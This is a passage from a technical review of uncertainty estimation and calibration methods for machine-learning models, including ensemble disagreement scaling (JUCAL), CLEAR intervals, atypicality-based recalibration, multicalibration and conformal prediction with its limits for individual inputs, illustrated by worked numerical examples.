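Mutual information gives a higher epistemic score to someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails than to someone who considers every bias equally likely, even though the first person has ruled out all but two biases. Wimmer and colleagues also want the score to stay the same when a distribution shifts without changing its width. But mutual information falls by about a tenth when a belief spread evenly over probabilities from 0.45 to 0.85 shifts to the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

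Alamri and colleagues reply that these requirements are constraints on the choice of loss. Mutual information follows from log loss, which penalises differences more heavily near 0 and 1, so shifting the predictions towards the middle lowers mutual information. Squared error penalises equal differences equally everywhere, so shifts don't change the variance split that follows from it. As for ignorance, mutual information depends on how far the possible predictions lie from their average, and that distance is greatest when each prediction is 0 or 1.

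The measure's original purpose supports this defence. Wimmer and colleagues note that Houlsby and colleagues introduced it in 2011 for active learning, which means choosing the examples whose labels would be most informative. If we know a coin has either two heads or two tails, one flip tells us which, but one flip tells us only a little about a coin that could have any bias. Mutual information is thus a sensible measure of how much we would learn from the next label, but a poor measure of how much there is left to learn, because a low value may only mean that learning will take many labels.

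The objection also applies, at least in part, to other measures. Gillis and Trappenberg describe alternatives that average the divergence between pairs of members. One of them is infinite when one member predicts 0 and another predicts 1, so it also ranks that case above complete ignorance. Grünefeld and colleagues write that the variance split avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues identified. It does avoid the problem with shifts, but it still ranks a belief divided between 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/4, above a uniform distribution, which has a variance of 1/12.

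Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the aleatoric estimate is also unreliable as long as there is epistemic uncertainty. Choosing a different loss does not solve this. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias cannot know how noisy its flips are, and the true entropy could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. Yet the entropy split gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance split attributes two thirds of the total to noise.

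## Recalibrating with disagreement or distance from the training data

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be far too low and still help with calibration. If the members of an ensemble disagree even slightly more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, a calibration map can take their disagreement as an input alongside the model's confidence and learn from labelled data how much to lower that confidence. Distance from the training data can be used in the same way.

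Let $s$ be the score and $u$ the second signal. The best confidence for inputs that share both values is the mean of their true probabilities, $c(s,u)=E[p^*(X)\mid s,u]$. For squared error, the grouping loss that remains is

$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(p^*\mid s,u)\big]=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(p^*\mid s)\big]-E\big[\mathrm{Var}(c(s,u)\mid s)\big]$$

The subtracted term is never negative, so with enough calibration data a second signal can't make the predictions worse on average. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs with a score of 0.90, 900 are familiar (accuracy 0.95) and 100 are unfamiliar (accuracy 0.45). A signal that separated them perfectly would remove the whole grouping loss of 0.0225. Suppose a cruder signal is high for 80 of the unfamiliar inputs and 90 of the familiar ones. The map then outputs 0.71 when the signal is high and 0.94 when it is low, and the grouping loss falls by about a third,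 to 0.015. Predictions for the 20 unfamiliar inputs with a low signal get worse, because their confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.94.

### Stretching the disagreement of an ensemble

In *JUCAL* (2026), Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues use the disagreement between ensemble members. Their method, whose name stands for joint uncertainty calibration, needs only the members' outputs and has two constants. It first divides every member's logits by $c_1$, as in temperature scaling. It then moves each member away from the members' mean by a factor of $c_2$, or towards the mean if $c_2$ is below 1. Finally, it converts each member's logits into probabilities and averages them. With $f_m$ for the logits of member $m$ and $\bar f$ for their mean, the result is

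$$\bar q(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f(x)+c_2\,\big(f_m(x)-\bar f(x)\big)}{c_1}\right)$$

With $c_1=c_2=1$, this is the ordinary ensemble average. The constant $c_1$ mainly changes the aleatoric estimate and $c_2$ the epistemic one, although each constant also affects the other estimate. Heiss and colleagues search a grid of values for the pair with the lowest log loss on the calibration set.

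In an example with two classes, two members, $c_1=1$ and $c_2=3$, the members' logits for the positive class are 2.0 and 2.2 on a familiar input and 1.0 and 3.2 on an unfamiliar one. The mean is 2.1 in both cases.

| Input | Logits | Confidence | Stretched logits | Confidence after stretching | Confidence with one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0 and 2.2 | 0.89 | 1.8 and 2.4 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
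| Unfamiliar | 1.0 and 3.2 | 0.85 | −1.2 and 5.4 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Stretching moves the two logits by equal amounts but changes the probabilities unequally. On the unfamiliar input, raising the higher logit from 3.2 to 5.4 adds only 3 points to that member's probability, already 96 per cent. Lowering the other logit from 1.0 to −1.2 reduces the other member's probability by 50 points. On the familiar input, both logits move by 0.2 and the average barely changes.

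The last column shows the result of applying a single temperature, 3.7, to the averaged probabilities. This also lowers the confidence on the unfamiliar input to 0.61, but it lowers the familiar input's to 0.64.

Only calibration inputs on which the members disagree affect the choice of $c_2$. Suppose the true probability is 0.89 for the familiar input and 0.60 for the unfamiliar one. Changing $c_2$ from 1 to 3 raises the expected log loss on the familiar input by about 0.00003 and lowers it on the unfamiliar input from 0.85 to 0.67. A few unfamiliar inputs can therefore affect the choice of $c_2$ more than thousands of familiar ones.

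### Results on text and images

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on stored predictions from language models that other researchers had fine-tuned for six text classification tasks. The models included versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 with 17 to 770 million parameters. Each task had one dataset with the full training set and one with a tenth of it, making 12 datasets in total. Heiss and colleagues built ensembles of 5 and 50 members from up to 125 models per dataset by repeatedly adding the model that most reduced the log loss on validation data. They compared JUCAL with temperature scaling of the averaged probabilities. The table gives the log loss on test data for the full training sets.

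| Dataset | Temperature scaling, 5 members | JUCAL, 5 members | Temperature scaling, 50 members | JUCAL, 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 0.0348 | 0.0290 | 0.0331 | 0.0288 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.1618 | 0.1479 | 0.1510 | 0.1423 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.1208 | 0.1143 | 0.1130 | 0.1090 |
| SetFit (sentence pairs) | 0.5431 | 0.4965 | 0.5309 | 0.4972 |
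| Tweets | 0.5012 | 0.4772 | 0.4758 | 0.4680 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.1018 | 0.1005 | 0.1042 | 0.0983 |

With five ensemble members, JUCAL had a lower log loss than temperature scaling on all 12 datasets, by between 1 and 17 per cent. With 50 members, its log loss was lower on 10. For the small training sets, the figures from Heiss and colleagues show a tie on tweets and a slightly higher log loss for JUCAL on IMDB (0.1257 against 0.1255), although they write that it did better on all 12.

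They also stress that five members with JUCAL can beat 50 members with temperature scaling, using a tenth of the computation per prediction. This happened on 5 of the 12 datasets, only one of which had a small training set, so JUCAL does not generally make up for having 45 fewer members. It is still a quick way to improve an existing ensemble, since fitting the constants took 13 minutes or less on an ordinary processor.

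Another measure was the number of classes the model had to list to include the right one 99 per cent of the time. On the sentence pairs, which have three classes, JUCAL reduced this number from 2.65 to 2.23 for the larger ensemble. On IMDB the number fell only from 1.11 to 1.10, and on the small DBpedia set it rose slightly for the five-member ensemble.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of stretching, because JUCAL also scales each member before averaging, whereas the baseline scales the average. Heiss and colleagues tested that change alone, which amounts to fixing $c_2$ at 1, and it came second to JUCAL overall. It also produced smaller sets of classes and better rankings of inputs by uncertainty than ordinary temperature scaling. Some of the gain in the table may therefore come from scaling before averaging. The benefit of $c_2$ is clearer for ECE, on which scaling members first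 was among the worst methods. JUCAL did at least as well as that method in all 24 text experiments.

Heiss and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and sets of handwritten digits and clothing. They present the results as graphs and conclude that, across text and images, competing methods almost never did significantly better than JUCAL on any measure.

### What the second constant cannot learn

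None of the tests on real data used unfamiliar inputs. Heiss and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the calibration and test examples came from the same source. Only their artificial examples include inputs outside the training region. In one, the ensemble members agree near the training data and disagree more farther away, but not enough to prevent high confidence. JUCAL increases their disagreement, and confidence falls far from the data. This shows that the method can work as intended, but not that it does so for a language model given an unusual text.

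Stretching has no effect if the members agree on the logits, because the difference $f_m-\bar f$ is then zero and $c_2$ drops out of the formula. If two members both give an unfamiliar input a logit of 2.1 and $c_1=1$, the confidence is 0.89 for any $c_2$. Members that share an encoder, like those in the tests on satellite images, are especially likely to agree.

If the calibration set contains no unfamiliar inputs, the fit sets $c_2$ using only disagreements on familiar inputs, which may have causes other than unfamiliarity. If the members disagree about familiar inputs more than their errors justify, the best $c_2$ is below 1 and reduces disagreement on every input. In the extreme case of $c_2=0$, every member takes on the mean logit. Confidence on the unfamiliar input in the example would then rise from 0.85 to 0.89, the same as on the familiar one.

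Linear extrapolation shows why the calibration set matters even if the formula could solve the problem. Suppose two members have logits of $1.8x$ and $2.2x$, the training data lie between −2 and 2, and a logit of $2x$ is correct there. With $c_2=5$, the slopes become 1 and 3, and confidence still approaches 1 for large $x$. Heiss and colleagues point out that a large enough $c_2$ can reverse this. In this example, one slope becomes negative when $c_2$ exceeds 10, and the average prediction then approaches one half far from the data. But $c_2=12$ would also lower the prediction at $x=1$ from 0.88, which is correct, to 0.69, so calibrating with log loss on familiar data would rule this value out.

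Ensemble disagreement may also be an unreliable signal. Fellaji and colleagues found that it often moved in the wrong direction as networks or training sets grew. A fitted $c_2$ can correct disagreement that is too low by the same factor everywhere, as may happen with larger networks, but it can't help if the members disagree about the wrong inputs. In tests by Heiss and colleagues, the epistemic estimate fell, as it should, when the training set was ten times larger, on all six tasks with 50 members and on five of the six with five members. These results are encouraging, but they compare only two training-set sizes.

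### Intervals for numerical predictions

For numerical outcomes, the usual output is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. In *CLEAR* (2025), Azizi, Bodik and colleagues construct its width from two parts. Simplified to a symmetric interval, their formula is

$$\hat f(x)\;\pm\;\big(\gamma_1\,a(x)+\gamma_2\,e(x)\big)$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction, $a(x)$ estimates the spread caused by noise and $e(x)$ the spread caused by lack of knowledge. In the main experiments, an ensemble of 100 models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, provides both $\hat f$ (the median prediction) and $e$ (the distance from the median to the outer predictions). For $a$, Azizi and colleagues train models to predict quantiles of the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and $\hat f$.

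Suppose $a$ is 2 for every input, while $e$ is 0.1 for a familiar input and 1 for an unfamiliar one. With $\gamma_1=1$ and $\gamma_2=5$, the intervals are ±2.5 and ±7. If a single constant multiplied both parts, it would have to be 2.33 to reach ±7 on the unfamiliar input, and the familiar interval would then be ±4.9, almost twice as wide as necessary.

The fit tests more than 4,000 values of the ratio $\gamma_2/\gamma_1$. For each, it finds the smallest $\gamma_1$ at which the intervals contain the required share of calibration outcomes. It then picks the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, which penalises both wide intervals and missed outcomes. For 95 per cent intervals, missing an outcome by one unit adds as much to the loss as 40 units of extra width.

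Azizi and colleagues tested the method on 17 datasets, with ten random splits each. The table shows how much worse the competing methods performed on average, after adjustment to the same coverage.

| Method | Interval width compared with CLEAR | Quantile loss compared with CLEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only, quantiles of the outcomes | 28.3% higher | 34.4% higher |
| Ensemble spread only | 17.5% higher | 15.8% higher |
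| Noise only, quantiles of the residuals | 3% higher | 9.4% higher |

The two noise-only methods differ mainly in what their quantile models predict, and that difference accounts for most of the 28 per cent. Once the noise estimate uses residuals, adding the ensemble's spread narrows the intervals by only about 3 per cent. Quantile loss improves by more than that, which suggests that the spread helps mostly by widening the intervals for inputs that need it and narrowing them for others.

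JUCAL's tests on real data did not check this away from the training data, but Azizi and colleagues did so in a simulation with known probabilities. They generated 100 datasets with one normally distributed input and aimed for 90 per cent coverage at every input value. The noise-only method (with residuals) covered too few outcomes where data were sparse. Intervals based only on the ensemble's spread covered slightly too few outcomes where data were plentiful and were much too wide elsewhere. CLEAR's coverage stayed close to 90 per cent throughout.

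In a case study on house prices in Ames, Iowa, the fitted constants changed sensibly with the data. With only two features per house, the epistemic part of the interval was 0.03 times as large as the aleatoric part. With all 80 features it was 7.7 times as large, and with 80 features but only a fifth of the training data it was 250 times as large. The exact value of that last figure means little, because the fitted ratio of the constants was 100, the highest value in the grid. With 80 features and all the data, CLEAR's intervals averaged about \$55,900, compared with \$57,600 for ensemble spread alone, and the two methods had practically equal quantile losses.

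Azizi and colleagues warn that fitting two constants may overfit a small calibration set, and the calibration sets they used all had at least 150 examples. Like JUCAL, CLEAR also depends on disagreement within the ensemble. If every model makes the same mistake on an unfamiliar input, $e(x)$ is near zero and no value of $\gamma_2$ will widen the interval.

### Distance in the space of features

Distance from the training data can reveal an unfamiliar input on which an ensemble would agree, and it requires only one network. Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, call an input atypical if it is improbable under every class:

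$$a(x)=-\max_y \ln P(x\mid y)$$

They estimate these densities by fitting one Gaussian per class to the training data's features in the penultimate layer.

An input's atypicality provides information about accuracy that confidence does not. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on ordinary ImageNet photographs together with the drawings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R. Among predictions with a confidence between 66 and 94 per cent, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 percentage points for the most typical fifth of inputs and by 35 for the most atypical fifth, so no function of confidence alone can correct both groups.

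A theorem in the same paper shows that this pattern can arise even if the model has the right form. The theorem covers logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, many features and a weak enough relation between inputs and labels. The fitted model is overconfident on average, and more so for inputs farther from the centre of the data. This difference is larger with fewer training examples. The effect of distance makes sense because an error in the fitted coefficients changes the logit more when the input is larger.

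The recalibration method multiplies the log probabilities by a factor that depends on atypicality,

$$\phi(a)=b_0+b_1a+b_2a^2$$

and then adds a fitted constant for each class. The factor $\phi$ acts like one divided by a temperature. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted separate temperatures to groups of inputs with similar atypicality, the more atypical groups needed higher ones. With balanced training data, their method improved calibration at all levels of atypicality. It performed about as well as a rival whose temperature function has millions of parameters, while their own has three plus one per class.

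They also classified photographs of skin conditions into nine categories and compared accuracy and calibration across skin tones. Their method had no access to skin tone, but it was 69 per cent accurate for its worst-served group, while ordinary temperature scaling was only 63 per cent accurate for its best-served group. Fitting a separate temperature for each skin tone gave almost the same results as using one for all. The gain in accuracy must come from the added class constants, because multiplying all log probabilities by the same positive factor can't change which class ranks first. The gain in calibration is harder to attribute, because the method changed the scaling and added the constants at the same time.

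For language models, Yuksekgonul and colleagues treated a prompt as more atypical the lower the probability the model assigned to it. A news report about an airline preparing for bankruptcy was among the most typical prompts, while one about a Houston businessman nicknamed Mattress Mack was more atypical than about 94 per cent of prompts. Using atypicality and the class constants raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca on film reviews from 82 to 91 per cent and also improved its calibration.

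The quadratic factor may raise confidence on inputs far more atypical than any in the calibration data. Suppose atypicality in the calibration set runs from 0 to 5 and the fit gives $\phi(a)=1-0.15a+0.01a^2$. The factor falls from 1 to 0.5 over that range, so the map lowers confidence as inputs become more atypical. But at $a=15$ the factor is back at 1, and at $a=20$ it is 2, which makes the network more confident than it was before recalibration.

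Density-aware calibration finds an input's nearest training examples in the features of several layers and computes a temperature from the average distance in each layer. Using several layers can help if the last one has discarded what makes an input unusual, because an earlier layer may still contain it.

A temperature that grows in proportion to distance can keep confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data. In the model with a logit of $2x$ and data between −2 and 2, let the temperature be 1 within that range and $1+0.5d$ at a distance $d$ outside it. The temperature is 5 at $x=10$ and 50 at $x=100$, so the scaled logit is 4 and the confidence 0.98 at both points. But every calibration input has a distance of zero, so the factor of 0.5 can't be estimated from the calibration data. At $x=10$, a factor of 0 would leave the confidence at 0.999999998, and a factor of 5 would lower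 it to 0.62. Real nearest-neighbour distances also vary within the training region, so a factor can be fitted there, but the fitted relation may not hold outside it. Roschewitz and colleagues saw clear gains from a distance-based temperature on mammograms but little gain on many other datasets.

### An extra class for unknown inputs

Temperature scaling can lower a model's confidence, but it still divides all the probability among the known classes. If the input might belong to none of them, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, the model also needs an "unknown" option. The standard rule, reject-or-classify, sets a threshold for an epistemic score $u(x)$. The model assigns "unknown" a probability of 1 if the score is above the threshold and classifies as usual otherwise.

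Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, replace the threshold with a logit for an extra class. They take a set of only familiar labelled images and relabel the 5 per cent with the highest $u$ as "unknown". They then fit a nonlinear function that converts $u$ into the extra logit, using log loss on the relabelled set.

Suppose a network gives a photograph logits of 3 for cat and 1 for dog. If the extra logit is −2, softmax gives 0.88 for cat, 0.12 for dog and less than 0.01 for unknown. If it is 4, the probabilities are 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71. Cat is 7.4 times as probable as dog in both cases, so the method can lower the probability that either class applies, but it can't make the choice between them less certain, as it should for a heavily blurred photograph of a cat.

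This limit may help explain the results on ImageNet. In the table, $u$ is the average distance to the nearest neighbours, and the ECE is in per cent. In the last three rows, "unknown" is always the right answer.

| Test images | Reject-or-classify | Unified calibration |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Artificial corruptions of known classes | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Artistic renditions of known classes | 54.5 | 57.4 |
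| Other objects that resemble known classes | 35.1 | 31.0 |
| Plants outside the known classes | 19.6 | 14.6 |
| Textures | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The method improved results on images from outside the known classes but slightly worsened them on altered images of known classes. With the other three signals, results on altered images changed less, ranging from no change to a gain of 1 point. The baseline is also easy to beat on calibration, because it assigns no intermediate probability to rejecting an image. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz did not compare their method with plain temperature scaling.

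The relabelling marks a calibration image as unknown exactly when $u$ is above the threshold, so a function that jumps from a very low to a very high logit at the threshold would fit perfectly and reproduce reject-or-classify. The gradual response therefore depends on choosing a function too smooth to make that jump. The probability of "unknown" measures how closely an image resembles the strangest 5 per cent of familiar images, which may differ from the chance that it belongs to no known class.

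The model also classifies an image, however unfamiliar, when the network is confident enough that its largest logit is above the extra one. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that a linear classifier with two classes can avoid this if $u$ grows faster than the logits, but the calibration data do not guarantee that it will.

The choice of signal mattered more than how it was combined with the logits. On textures, reject-or-classify was wrong for 10.5 per cent of images when the signal was nearest-neighbour distance and 52.9 per cent when it was the largest logit. Unified calibration changed these figures by only 1 to 3 points. Distance to the closest class mean, adjusted for how the features vary, worked best on images that resemble known classes, but its error on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the largest logit. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz doubt that any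 signal can work everywhere without strong assumptions. They ask whether a network that recognises shapes should assign high uncertainty to a known shape in a colour absent from its training data. A distance that ignores colour would be small for this object, whereas one that includes colour may lead to the rejection of an object the network would have classified correctly.

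## Guarantees for groups of inputs, and why they stop short of single inputs

A signal such as distance can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but recalibrating with it does not guarantee correct predictions for either group. A more direct approach is to list the groups that matter and require predictions to be right on average within each. This works for groups with enough labelled examples, but it cannot be extended to every individual input without assumptions about the data.

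### Calibration within every group on a list

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a predictor multicalibrated if it is calibrated on every group in a chosen collection. For each group $S$ and each prediction $v$, this means

$$\big|\,E[p^*(X)\mid X\in S,\ q(X)=v]-v\,\big|\le\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. The definition exempts a share $\alpha$ of each group, since some predictions occur too rarely to check. Groups may overlap, so one patient can count among women, smokers and people over 60.

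For instance, predicting a one-half chance of heads for every coin in the bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins is calibrated over the whole bag, but fails once the collection of groups includes the two-headed coins, which always land heads.

Their algorithm starts from a prediction of one half for every input and sorts predictions into bins. It then repeats three steps:

1. For each group and bin, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency of the outcome.
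2. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift all predictions in that group and bin by the difference, and cut them off at 0 and 1.
3. Sort the new predictions into bins and start again, until no such gap remains.

A correction for one group can upset another that overlaps with it, so it isn't obvious that the process ends. The proof follows the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. Suppose a group and bin contain a share $\beta$ of all inputs, and their true probabilities exceed the predictions by $\nu$ on average. Adding $\nu$ to these predictions reduces the distance by

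$$\beta\,E\big[(p^*-q)^2-(p^*-q-\nu)^2\big]=\beta\,(2\nu^2-\nu^2)=\beta\nu^2$$

and cutting off at 0 and 1 can only reduce it further. The distance is at most ¼ at the start and can never be negative. If every correction closes a gap of at least 0.05 for at least 1 per cent of inputs, there can be no more than 10,000 corrections. Errors in the estimated frequencies raise this limit but do not remove it.

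The same steps work on a trained model's scores, including those of the 1,000 inputs scored 0.90. If the collection contains two groups, the unfamiliar inputs and all inputs, the first correction lowers the predictions for the unfamiliar inputs to their accuracy of 0.45. That leaves only the familiar inputs at 0.90, and if the tolerance is below 0.05, a second correction raises them to their accuracy of 0.95. The two corrections reduce the squared distance by 0.02025 and 0.00225, which add up to the full grouping loss of 0.0225.

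This requires a rule that identifies unfamiliar inputs, so group membership serves as the second signal. Calibration within the group can also hide differences between its inputs. A confidence of 0.45 on every unfamiliar input would still pass if the model were always right on 45 of them and always wrong on the other 55.

Calibration on every possible group would amount to perfect prediction, which is impossible to achieve from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that are simple to compute, such as combinations of four attributes or small decision trees. The number of labels their algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but rises steeply as the allowed error or the size of the smallest group shrinks. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), halving the calibration error takes about eight times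 as many labels in the worst case, compared with four times for ordinary calibration.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibrating any model raises its squared error at most slightly, and that any large changes this makes to the predictions improve their accuracy.

Group-wise checks find errors that overall checks miss. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) compares several models and calibration methods on data from a US population survey and a 1998 data-mining competition. In most cases, its measure of miscalibration was significantly larger across subgroups than for the whole population. Isotonic regression, which ignores groups, was still a strong baseline, so group-aware methods may not always justify their added complexity. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that needs no explicit list of protected groups and is now part of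 hundreds of models in use at Meta.

### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction instead guarantees that a set of possible outcomes contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The set is a list of labels, called a prediction set, when the outcomes are classes, and a prediction interval when they are numerical.

The usual version needs a trained model and a calibration set. Each calibration example gets a nonconformity score, which is high if its label fits the model's prediction badly. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. With $n$ examples and a target of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

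$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

counted from the smallest. For 99 examples and a target of 90 per cent, this is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.80. The prediction set for a new input then contains every label with a nonconformity score of at most 0.80, meaning a predicted probability of at least 0.20. For a photograph with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, the set is cat and dog.

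The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Scoring the new example with its true label brings the number of nonconformity scores to 100. If the new example is no different in kind from the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. There is therefore a 90 per cent chance that it is among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true label. Ties can only raise the coverage. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model produces larger sets.

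The argument holds only if the 100 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but photographs from a new camera may violate it because their scores may tend to rank near the top.

Even with exchangeable data, the 90 per cent coverage is an average over inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for the effect of a drug, with 95 per cent coverage. If one patient in 20 is under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of these patients and still reach 95 per cent coverage by being right for everyone else. CLEAR's intervals adapt to the input, but their coverage guarantee is also an average.

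An example from Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, shows how coverage can fail for rare inputs in particular. The input and the outcome are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The input says nothing about the outcome, so the sensible 90 per cent interval is ±1.64 everywhere. But the smallest region of the plane that contains 90 per cent of the points is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. Reading prediction intervals off this disc gives:

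| Input | Interval | Coverage at this input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.15 | 97% |
| 1 | ±1.90 | 94% |
| 2 | ±0.78 | 56% |
| Beyond ±2.15 | empty | 0% |

Average coverage is exactly 90 per cent, yet about 3 per cent of inputs get no coverage at all.

### Why no method can cover every input

Suppose a method receives 1,000 labelled photographs and returns the set "cat" for a new one. If a region around the new photograph contains one input in a million, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 examples came from it. Now suppose a second distribution is identical except that every photograph in this region shows a dog. The labelled data would almost always look the same, so the method would again return "cat" and be wrong for the entire region. For its guarantee to hold at every input under both distributions, the set must also include "dog". The same reasoning applies to every other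 label.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman turned this idea into theorems about methods that guarantee a coverage of $1-\alpha$ at almost every input, for every possible distribution of the data. For classification, Vovk proves that such a method must include each label with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. With ten classes and a target of 95 per cent, the average set therefore has at least 9.5 classes. With the same target, intervals for numerical outcomes are infinitely long at least 95 per cent of the time. A procedure that ignores the data does equally well by returning every possible answer 95 per cent of the time and an empty set otherwise.

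The theorems do not apply to an input that has a positive probability of occurring. A method can then base its answer solely on earlier examples of that exact input, and with enough of them it can give a narrow answer, as with a coin that someone has flipped 1,000 times. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, so each could recur. But the argument holds almost unchanged when an exact repeat is very unlikely, because an input seen at most once provides no frequency to compare with a prediction.

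Guaranteeing coverage for every group above a certain size might be enough. Barber and colleagues consider 95 per cent coverage for every group that makes up at least 10 per cent of the population. A crude way to get this is to use intervals with 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5 per cent of the population, fell within one such group, they would make up at most 5 per cent of it. Barber and colleagues prove that, when inputs are continuous, essentially no method can produce shorter intervals than the crude one. With normally distributed noise, the intervals grow from ±1.96 to ±2.81 standard deviations. For groups as small as 0.1 per cent of the population, the crude method needs 99.995 per cent coverage, or ±4.06 standard deviations.

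The requirement is demanding because "every group" includes groups that nobody could describe in advance, such as the inputs on which the intervals happen to fail. Restricting the list of groups makes the problem easier. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a list by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups on it can divide in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small relative to the data available for the smallest group, their method gives intervals close to the best of their type. If it is more than about twice the number of examples, and the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data, no method does better than the crude one.

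A list of all groups of similar inputs can be too rich for the dataset. If similarity means distance between pixel values, the groups are balls, and the list's VC dimension is one more than the number of values per input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the VC dimension is 150,529, which is too high for a dataset of 75,000 photographs.

### Smaller groups have fewer labels

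When the groups are few and do not overlap, Vovk computes the threshold for a new input only from calibration examples in its own group. He gives the example of a predictor with an advertised error rate of 5 per cent that is wrong for 10 per cent of men and no women. Using separate thresholds for men and women guarantees an error rate of at most 5 per cent for each group.

Each group then needs at least $1/\alpha-1$ labelled examples of its own, because the threshold's rank cannot exceed the number of examples. That means 9 examples for 90 per cent coverage, 19 for 95 per cent and 99 for 99 per cent. With fewer, the standard rule returns every possible answer. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that other rules face a similar limit. Without further assumptions, any deterministic rule that uses only the group's own labels must also return every possible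 answer when there are fewer labels than this and none of them reveals an error.

Meeting the minimum is not much comfort either, because the guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that someone might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that a small set can give coverage far below the target. For a target of 95 per cent and scores without ties, the risk can be calculated:

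| Labels in the group | Threshold | Chance that true coverage in the group is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 19 | none, every answer included | 0 |
| 19 | largest score | 13.5% |
| 99 | 95th smallest | 2.5% |
| 999 | 950th smallest | below 0.001% |

Calibrating separately for every combination of overlapping groups takes many labels. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so 19 labels for each would require at least 19,456. Aldirawi and Guo avoid this by calibrating a set for each original group and merging the sets for all groups that might apply. The merged sets keep the guarantee but can be larger than necessary. Aldirawi and Guo also calibrate the merged set directly, which sometimes makes it smaller and sometimes larger.

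The choice of groups is therefore a compromise, because a guarantee for a narrower group is more informative about an individual input, but its threshold is based on fewer labels. If the calibration set contained only ten of the unfamiliar inputs, a 95 per cent guarantee for them as a group would require listing every class. A named group with no labels would also require the full list, which is uninformative but is at least a visible warning.

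A kind of input that nobody has named comes with no such warning. If it first appears after calibration, it gets the threshold of whatever group it falls into, and exchangeability no longer holds. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise notes that conformal intervals do not control extrapolation beyond the calibration data. Multicalibration cannot correct this either, because there are no outcomes to compare the predictions with.

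### What recent methods assume

Assuming only exchangeability, average coverage limits the share of inputs that can have poor coverage. Colombo (2026) notes in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that if average coverage is 95 per cent, at least 90 per cent of inputs must have coverage of at least 50 per cent. Otherwise, more than a tenth of inputs would have an error rate above one half, and the average error would exceed 5 per cent. The bound is weak, and it does not identify which inputs have coverage below 50 per cent.

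A second bound is tighter if coverage varies little between inputs. Colombo estimates this variation from each input's nearest neighbours and gets a variance of about 0.007 on CIFAR-10. Much of this variance may be sampling noise, which would make the bound too pessimistic. The estimate appears to use about eight neighbours per input, and averages over eight examples would have a variance of about 0.006 even if coverage were 95 per cent for every input.

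Other methods replace per-input coverage with a weaker requirement. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) restates per-input coverage in terms of weighted averages. For a prediction set $C(X)$, the condition is

$$E\big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\big]\ge 0$$

for every non-negative weighting $f$ of the inputs, where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. Requiring this for all weightings is impossible, but a method can aim for it on a limited family. If $f$ is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the condition is coverage for that group.

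*Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) uses weightings built from $d$ chosen functions of the input, and cites a bound by Gibbs and colleagues (2025) on the error in coverage. The bound is $Kd/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples and $K$ limits how strongly a weighting can concentrate on a few inputs. With 20 functions and 10,000 calibration examples, the coverage error is at most 2 percentage points for a group with a tenth of the population ($K = 10$), and at most 20 points for a group with a hundredth ($K = 100$). The bound applies when nonconformity scores vary continuously.

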